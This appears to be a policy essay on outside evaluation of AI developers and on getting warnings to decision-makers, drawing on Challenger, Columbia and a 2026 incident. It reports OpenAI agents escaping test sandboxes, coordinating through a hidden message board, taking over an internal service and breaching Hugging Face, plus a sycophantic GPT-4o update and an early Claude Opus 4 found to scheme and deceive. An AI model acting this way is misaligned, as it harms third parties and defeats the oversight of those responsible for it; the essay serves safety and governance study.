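OpenAI's older contracts gave it close to a veto over what outside evaluators published. The excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to submit any publication for written approval and to keep confidential anything they learned by using an unreleased model. The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator might not have been free to explain what it could not report.

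The November 2026 terms are better on this point. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI keeps the right to ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. According to Apollo, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

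The ban on removing unfavourable findings is valuable but hard to enforce. Nearly all the evidence from inside a company is confidential, so a developer that disliked a finding could usually give a legitimate-sounding reason for redacting the evidence behind it. The finding would then appear without support, and people discount unsupported criticism most easily. Apollo's right to describe the damage done by redactions is therefore the more important protection.

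METR's investigation shows how such a right works in practice. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. In a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. If OpenAI had insisted on an important deletion and the two could not agree how to describe it, METR would have had to change that statement, which would have alerted readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* carries a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

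The statement covers only deletions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of some passages. Much of this was probably ordinary editing, but a reader of the published version can't tell whether a warning was stronger in the draft.

**Delay.** OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, published in September 2026, give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. Security researchers commonly do the same, because criminals can use a published attack until somebody blocks it. That reasoning applies well to a way around a model's safeguards, but less well to a finding that training rewards deception, which no outsider can readily exploit. Delay in that case mainly gives the developer time to prepare its answer, and if the model comes out in the meantime, customers start using it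 without knowing about the fault. Setting a date after which the evaluator may publish regardless would limit the harm.

**Internal models.** Transluce has editorial control over its report but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Developers have commercial reasons for such a rule, since competitors can use results from an unreleased model to learn what is coming. But the rule perversely blocks publication of any finding serious enough to stop a release, because the model then stays internal. If Transluce had found the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it could not have published them while the model remained unreleased.

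OpenAI does not always need such a rule. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and METR was able to publish a long account of what the agents did, with some details removed.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's management can't use redaction to keep a result from the people who oversee it. But the public would have to trust the committee to act on whatever the published version leaves out.

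### When the two sides disagree

Transluce must first take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if the normal route fails. No step involves anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

The other recourse is to go public, as Apollo did less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and said Apollo was trying to influence a decision while talks continued.

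Chen's word "initial" is a real defence, because Apollo's assessment has two stages and OpenAI could widen access later. But if Meinke's description is accurate and access stays the same, Apollo could only partly test the first of its four claims and would have little evidence on the other three. Nightingale similarly judged in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's scope.

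Apollo had little to lose by complaining about terms it had never fully accepted. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. A group hoping for another invitation might have stayed quiet.

### What the companies promised

The programme grew out of a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on September 12, 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

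Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that limited access is a problem across the whole programme, because the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because they show assessors what they have overlooked.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

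OpenAI is voluntarily letting the assessors see training records, unreleased models and internal tests that outsiders rarely see. But Altman promised more. Employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague, and they can read its internal messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's. OpenAI could still fulfil the pledge. It and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

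Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators employee-level access before OpenAI did, and Altman was responding to that promise. It is harder to judge what Anthropic has delivered. METR spent three weeks inside the company in March 2026, but that was before the pledge and so doesn't count towards fulfilling it. In November METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own model development, and its conclusions led to calls for new regulation. The assessment shows that an outsider could publish uncomfortable results about Anthropic, but it doesn't establish that the assessors had anything like an employee's access. NPR cites it as an example of what outside evaluators were already achieving, not as a product of the new programmes.

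Even full access might achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" in either case. A contract can guarantee that a finding reaches a committee, but the committee still has to act on it.

### A minimum standard for evaluators

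There is a standard for outside evaluations in general, though OpenAI may be right that none exists for embedded work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency. The developer should not control the evaluator's conclusions, and the evaluator should have enough access to support them and should tell readers what conditions it worked under.

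A shared standard makes reports easier to compare. Suppose two evaluators each find no sign of deception, one after a week with a finished model and the other after four months with training records. If both describe their conditions under the same headings, a reader can see that the second result is stronger evidence. A small evaluator can also cite the standard in negotiations instead of arguing for each condition from scratch.

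Transluce has committed to using the AEF-1 standard to disclose the conditions of its pilot, but those conditions may not meet the standard. AEF-1 is also voluntary, so its effect depends on whether evaluators are willing to decline work with a developer that refuses the minimum conditions, or at least to say publicly that it refused.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

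Arguments about who should choose and pay an evaluator usually rest on plausible reasoning about incentives, but there is experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat. Larger polluting plants there had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

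The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent teams later remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with those checks.

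Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if many were invented. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

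Pollution also fell, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear once the regulator had accurate figures.

The new system differs from Transluce's pilot in most respects:

| | Gujarat's new system | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Random assignment | OpenAI chooses the organisation and approves its staff |
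| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Independent re-check | Yes, on a random sample | None announced |
| Reward for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | None announced |
| Yardstick | Legal pollution limits | No agreed limit |
| Who gets the full report | The regulator | OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board |

Evaluators who refuse payment solve only part of the problem that the Gujarat experiment addressed. Under the old system, an auditor who reported honestly risked losing the client. The new system removed that risk because the plant no longer chose or paid its auditor. Transluce takes no money, but OpenAI still decides whether to invite it back. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much financial independence alone helps an evaluator.

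Re-checking may be the easiest feature for AI developers to copy. A second evaluator could reread a random fifth of the transcripts the first had examined, and the two could publish how often they disagreed. This would be especially useful where evaluators hand much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, as METR did. It would need no new law, only a developer willing to give two organisations the same access. It would be a weaker test than in Gujarat, because two readers can reasonably disagree about whether a model was being deceptive, while a second instrument in the same chimney should give a similar reading.

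Random assignment would be harder. Only a few organisations have the skills and security arrangements to work inside a frontier developer, and choosing among them at random would add little independence if the developer had approved them all. More importantly, Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit and had to accept the auditor they were given. OpenAI's programme is voluntary, so the company could decline to take part if it were assigned an evaluator it didn't want.

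## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the work

The person who notices a problem in a large organisation usually can't halt the work, so a correct finding has to reach someone who can. It may stay inside one team, or someone may log it as a different and smaller kind of problem. It may also reach a manager who understands it but has a deadline to meet.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

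In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests, including a benchmark called ExploitGym, in sandboxes and without many of its usual safeguards, to see the models' full ability. During the tests, the models, working as agents, escaped the sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face. The outside investigation did not cover the company's response, so most of what is known about it comes from OpenAI.

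According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw the first signs in late May, six weeks before the attack. An agent was using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately left each other notes. Agents were also accessing the internet without permission. Both behaviours were central to the attack.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. The alert may have seemed ordinary to them because a hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking.

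Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7.

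By the end of July 8, the agents had internet access again and a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched its own findings. OpenAI made its role public on July 21. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done.

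### Why the May observation did not reach the July responders

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They saw a compromised server and repaired it. OpenAI adds that behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams.

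The category determines what people try to fix. A security engineer who finds an intruder looks for the hole the intruder used. Someone who studies misaligned models would also ask why a model was behaving like an intruder and whether it would look for another hole. The responders closed the holes they knew about, and the agents found others within about a day of the restart.

The explanation fits the May observation better than the June one. On June 27, eight days before the July incident, the responders themselves connected the activity to a message board. People whose job was to answer security alerts therefore had the crucial fact, but the leaders still didn't learn of it. In August, OpenAI said it was continuing to review the practices that had shaped its response.

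Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI says that one team knew. The distinction matters when designing a remedy. If leaders knew and carried on, they need different incentives, but if they didn't know, the company needs a better way of getting information to them.

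OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, also differ over blame. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the technical report, it wrote "could have", admitting a missed opportunity but not a mistake.

### Warnings that met a deadline

Other warnings did reach senior executives. Months before the attack, two employees emailed them to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols in response, according to Business Standard's reprint of the story's opening, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing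 enough about security* (2026).

A longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. Pusateri also said the company recognised it needed to move faster, had slowed some of its AI development and was changing how it secured research and testing.

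A release date has no bearing on whether monitoring is adequate. If the executives gave no other answer, they dismissed the warning. As reported, Pusateri didn't say what happened to the two emails, and the existence of internal channels is irrelevant because the warning had already reached top executives. The full emails aren't public, so it isn't clear whether the employees meant the tests that later went wrong. But they were at least worried about a real weakness. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning were not running on the tests involved in the attack.

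Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The staff worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets, which is a different danger from models escaping. The accounts are anonymous and one-sided, but they suggest that access to the board is not enough if the board and managers have other priorities.

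A warning can stall in a company's official reporting channel. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations through OpenAI's official reporting programme. 凤凰网科技 reports that nothing happened until Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of information security. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A researcher without friends at the company might have waited much longer.

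### The night before Challenger

A well-documented warning that failed to stop the work preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, published its report that June.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, pressure inside the rocket pushed the metal walls of the joint slightly apart, and the rubber had to spring into the widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. If the first ring was too slow, hot gas could burn past it, and the second might no longer be in a position to seal.

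On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA. They expected the rings to be at about 30°F (−1°C) the next morning. They recommended against launching with rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any previous flight. After that flight, a year earlier, they had found soot beyond the first ring, a sign that gas had leaked past it.

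Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the evidence was inconsistent, since gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against a launch, but a senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in the room then agreed to recommend a launch.

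NASA approved launches through a series of levels, and Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level. The officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

The engineers could also have made a stronger case from data they already had. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been less than a half-percent chance that the seven flights with damage included the four coldest. Nobody on the call presented the data this way, and the engineers had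 only a few hours to prepare.

### Who has to prove what

Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had been expected that night to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. NASA's reviews normally required the opposite, that a contractor show its equipment was ready to fly.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, so nobody could show from flight experience whether they would hold at 30°F. Such a lack of evidence means waiting if managers have to show that a launch is safe, but launching if engineers have to show that it is dangerous. When NASA asked Boisjoly to put numbers on the danger, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

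Mulloy's questions were reasonable in themselves. NASA's managers were supposed to attack weak arguments, and Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch. But the managers should have been at least as demanding about the argument for flying, because weaknesses in Thiokol's case didn't show that the launch was safe.

Taken literally, a rule requiring managers to prove that a complicated system is completely safe would prevent every launch, because nobody can prove that. To be workable, the rule needs a stated standard, such as flying only in conditions that earlier tests have covered. At OpenAI, the corresponding question on July 7 was whether anyone had to show that the agents would stay confined, or only that the responders had closed the known holes. OpenAI says the restart came after the repairs and does not mention testing the agents' behaviour beforehand.

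### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers and engineers had, over several years, come to accept damage that the design was never meant to allow. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account the managers mostly followed the rules, and she rejected the common view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

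The space shuttle's designers had expected hot gas to do no damage to its O-rings. On the second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one by 0.053 inches. Engineers investigated, found in tests that a ring would still seal with deeper damage than that, and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. Later damage looked normal to them if it fell within the accepted range. When it went beyond that range, they analysed it again and widened the range. Each step had a technical justification, and each safe return seemed to support it.

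The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, attacked one of these justifications. NASA had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the damage had gone only a third as deep as it would need to go for an O-ring to fail. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry undamaged. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its design has failed even though it hasn't collapsed.

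Vaughan's explanation makes a remedy harder to find. If NASA's managers were following the rules, then replacing them or enforcing the rules more strictly might well have led to the same decision.

Every complex machine behaves unexpectedly, and engineers would never finish anything if they stopped for each surprise. When a surprise causes damage, they can ask whether they understand why the damage stopped where it did. If they know the mechanism and can predict its limits, accepting the damage may be sound engineering. NASA's engineers could not reliably predict how deep the next burn would go, so an earlier shallow burn gave little assurance.

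OpenAI's case partly resembles this, because agents had broken the rules in May and June without obvious harm and the work went on. But the July leaders apparently hadn't heard of the message board and so couldn't have come to regard it as normal. Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" fits them better. She used the term for the way that dividing work among specialists and levels of management hides information from people who need it, even when nobody intends to conceal anything. Normalisation might explain the on-call staff's advice on June 27, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the staff's reasons.

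### The same failures at Columbia

On February 1, 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger disaster, the shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its seven crew members. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during reentry. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to strike the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions with available images. NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as something to repair between flights.

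Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch and wanted military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit. They made three requests but got no pictures. One request went through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, which made it look less urgent to managers. Managers also wanted to know whether the pictures were a mandatory requirement. To establish that, the engineers would have had to show that the damage was probably serious, but they needed the pictures to find out whether it was.

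Without pictures, the engineers relied partly on a software model that NASA had calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Managers heard the uncertain results, concluded that the foam posed no danger to the flight and continued the mission. They were also under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and treating foam as a danger could have delayed later launches.

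The board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the Columbia accident as the foam did. It found that NASA had repeated the failures behind Challenger by accepting a known fault because earlier flights had survived it, and by making engineers prove that there was danger. The board suggested that a single manager could have made a difference by asking the engineers to prove that Columbia was undamaged.

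### Choices in an escalation procedure

An escalation procedure sets out how a warning is passed on and what happens once it is received. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began writing one for misaligned models, with triggers based on severity, named teams and clearer rules on who can stop or restart work. Any developer writing one has to decide who can stop work, what triggers a stop, who must be told and what staff should record. It also has to allow for the problems false alarms cause.

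#### Who may halt the work

If anyone is allowed to stop a test, the person who first sees the danger doesn't have to persuade a superior. But some stops will be needless, and junior staff may not dare to use their formal authority. On-call specialists are better informed and available at night, though on-call staff at OpenAI advised letting the June run continue. Executives can weigh a stop against the rest of the company's work, but they take longer to reach and are usually responsible for the schedule.

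A developer can get most of these benefits by letting many people pause a test but only a few restart it, because a pause is easy to reverse and a restart exposes everyone to the danger again. Whoever approves the restart should not be responsible for the release date, and should see evidence both that the particular hole is closed and that the behaviour has stopped.

#### What triggers a halt

People can use judgement to deal with surprises, but when tired or hurried they can talk themselves into carrying on. A fixed trigger decides in advance when to stop. Under a rule OpenAI has adopted for its most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue.

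The events of July 19 illustrate how such a rule could help. The security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents were reading secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) puts the number of secrets at 956, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If the alert had counted as severe and paged someone at once, the rule would have called for a pause by about 12:33.

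OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring for these behaviours after studying the incident. The page would also have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it, and the response on June 27 gives some reason to doubt that they would have.

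Fixed triggers work only for dangers that someone has thought of. OpenAI plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents among its triggers, which would have covered the May observation, but the next incident may look different. A useful additional trigger would raise the warning a level when the same anomaly occurs a second time, even if no harm has followed. This would make it harder for people to get used to an anomaly because it has caused no harm so far.

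#### What false alarms cost

Dangerous events are rare, so even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms. If ten of 100,000 test runs are dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs, it will produce about 1,009 alerts, of which nine (0.9%) are real.

Pausing on every alert is still worthwhile if

chance that the alert is real × harm the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

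With these numbers, a pause is worthwhile only if the harm it might prevent is at least 112 times as bad as the pause itself. Interrupting a test for half an hour would easily meet that condition if the danger is a break-in at another company, but stopping training for two weeks might not. It therefore makes sense to pause briefly on weak evidence and to require stronger evidence for a long halt.

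The calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on responders. After several hundred of them, responders may start clearing alerts without looking properly, and the monitor will catch fewer dangers in practice than in tests. A quick second check can help. If it removed 90% of the false alarms but also removed one of the nine real ones, responders would face 108 alerts instead of 1,009, and about one in 14 would be real.

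#### Who must be told

A warning sent only to the team running a test reaches people who understand it, but they may also want the test to finish. Sending it to everyone creates noise, and each recipient may assume somebody else is dealing with it. A reasonable compromise is to name one person who must respond and copy both security and alignment specialists, since either group alone may misread the event.

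Unresolved objections should also go to whoever gives final approval, even if a manager lower down considers the matter settled. This would take more of senior leaders' time, but a developer could limit the burden by passing on only cases in which a specialist still believes the work is unsafe. Thiokol's engineers would have met that condition the night before Challenger's launch.

#### What is written down

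The record should include at least the alert, the decision, who made it and why. Recording what would change the decision also helps. If the June 27 responders had written that the run could continue unless agents gained new privileges or kept using the message board, anyone who found that note on July 5 would have had grounds to keep the tests closed. The note has to be easy to find, preferably filed under the name of the affected system, because the next responder may not know about the earlier event.

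Records take time to write, and they can become evidence against the company. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. A company's lawyers might prefer staff to discuss warnings by phone. But if staff leave no record, the next shift has to rediscover the problem, and a manager can overrule a warning without giving a reason that others can examine.

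## Deciding whether a finding should stop a launch

When decision-makers receive a warning, they usually also have good test scores, a planned release date and colleagues who think the product is ready. They have to judge how much weight to give the warning relative to the other evidence, and how much harm they would do by wrongly launching or wrongly stopping the launch.

### Testers against user ratings: GPT-4o

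On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

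Before the launch, experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

The evidence for launching looked stronger, and OpenAI chose to launch. Automated tests gave generally good results. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

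By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of the "vibe checks".

The users' approval was also weaker evidence than it seemed. As part of the update, OpenAI trained the model using a reward for the kind of responses that earned a thumbs-up from users, and the A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI was therefore partly testing the model on something it had trained the model to do, and a model that had learned to flatter users would score well.

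Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give direct feedback.

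### How much a flag is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a vague warning can justify a delay. Suppose 5% of models that are nearly ready for release have a serious fault. Testers flag 80% of the faulty models, but also 15% of the sound ones. After a flag, the chance that the model is faulty is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.04 / 0.1825 ≈ 22%

The flag is probably a false alarm, but a delay can still be the better choice. Suppose that shipping a faulty model causes a loss of 100 and a delay causes a loss of 10, in whatever unit the developer uses. Shipping the flagged model has an expected loss of about 22, so the developer should delay. With these losses, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. Without a flag, the chance would be only about 1%, and the developer should ship.

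Good user ratings can change the answer, but only if faulty models tend to get worse ratings than sound ones. Suppose 90% of sound models get good ratings. Perhaps only 30% of faulty models do if the fault annoys people, but 95% might if it pleases them, as flattery does. The table applies these rates to 4,000 models, assuming that testers and users judge independently.

| Models | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
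|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Flagged by testers | 160 | 570 | 22% |
| Flagged, but rated well; fault annoys users | 48 | 513 | 9% |
| Flagged, but rated well; fault pleases users | 152 | 513 | 23% |

If the fault would annoy users, good ratings lower the chance that the model has it to just below 10%, and the developer can reasonably ship. If the fault would please users, good ratings slightly raise that chance. Before setting a flag aside because users are happy, a developer should therefore ask whether the fault testers reported would make users unhappy.

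The case for delay depends on three assumptions that a developer could dispute.

First, the calculation assumes that the extra time will reveal the fault. If further testing finds only half of the faults, a delay prevents an expected loss of about 11 but causes a loss of 10, which makes it barely worthwhile. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, so another week of the same tests would probably have achieved little. The company needed a new test based on what the testers had noticed.

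Second, the developer has to count all the harm a faulty launch could cause. A delay costs the company money, but much of the harm from a bad model falls on users and other people outside the company. A company that counted only a third of the harm would estimate the expected harm from shipping at about 7 and would launch.

Third, shipping a faulty model is worse when the developer can't undo the harm. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's update within days, which makes its decision to launch easier to defend, though withdrawing the update did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. If a model helps criminals break into computers, withdrawing it does not undo the break-ins that have already happened.

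### Outside advice against release: Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and related behaviour. Apollo found that the model "schemes and deceives at such high rates" that Anthropic should not deploy it to customers or inside the company. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes this advice but also reports that Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough for its scheming to cause a catastrophe.

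Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed the results "largely but not entirely" to a fault it had not yet fixed in that version, a tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it).

Apollo's advice concerned an earlier version that never became the product, so Anthropic did not overrule it by releasing a later version on May 22, 2025. The system card included Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment. After many person-months of work, the investigators reported no evidence of systematic deception, though they said it was hard to rule out with certainty.

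But Apollo apparently didn't test the final version. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* includes a comment calling this "a strange choice" after such a strong warning. An obvious fault can hide subtler ones. If obedience to the system prompt explained most of the deception, something else must have explained the rest, and repeating Apollo's tests on the repaired model would have been a good way to see how much remained.

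The finding reached people with authority and appears to have changed the product. The checking was the weak part, because Anthropic did the published work on the final version itself. Outsiders know this much only because Anthropic included the advice in its system card. Similar advice to another developer could have gone unnoticed, since Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for publishing such documents late or not at all (Fortune, 2025).

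### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different departments, and management can reject its recommendations. OpenAI said in 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Under the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who judged whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its abilities. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Under its 2025 framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council were to review the company's plan once a model neared a dangerous level of ability.

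All these arrangements leave the decision inside the company. Giving the decision to named individuals makes it clear whom to blame, but they may also be responsible for revenue. A committee brings in more kinds of expertise, but no single member has to answer for a bad launch.

These bodies also deal mainly with dangers listed in the safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harms, such as those from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model that flatters people doesn't reach any of its thresholds. OpenAI therefore made the GPT-4o decision through its ordinary process for product updates. Its promise to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch was meant to fill this gap.

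In its accounts of the GPT-4o launch and the August 2026 pause, OpenAI attributed the decisions only to "we". Readers can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group gave an opinion or whether management followed it, so they can't judge how much influence the company's advisers have.

### When a model may have crossed a threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI acted as though Astra had reached that level. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

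This was one of several overlapping pauses. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before resuming it. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and tested them with attacks. On August 18, a significant number of Astra training runs and evaluations were still on hold.

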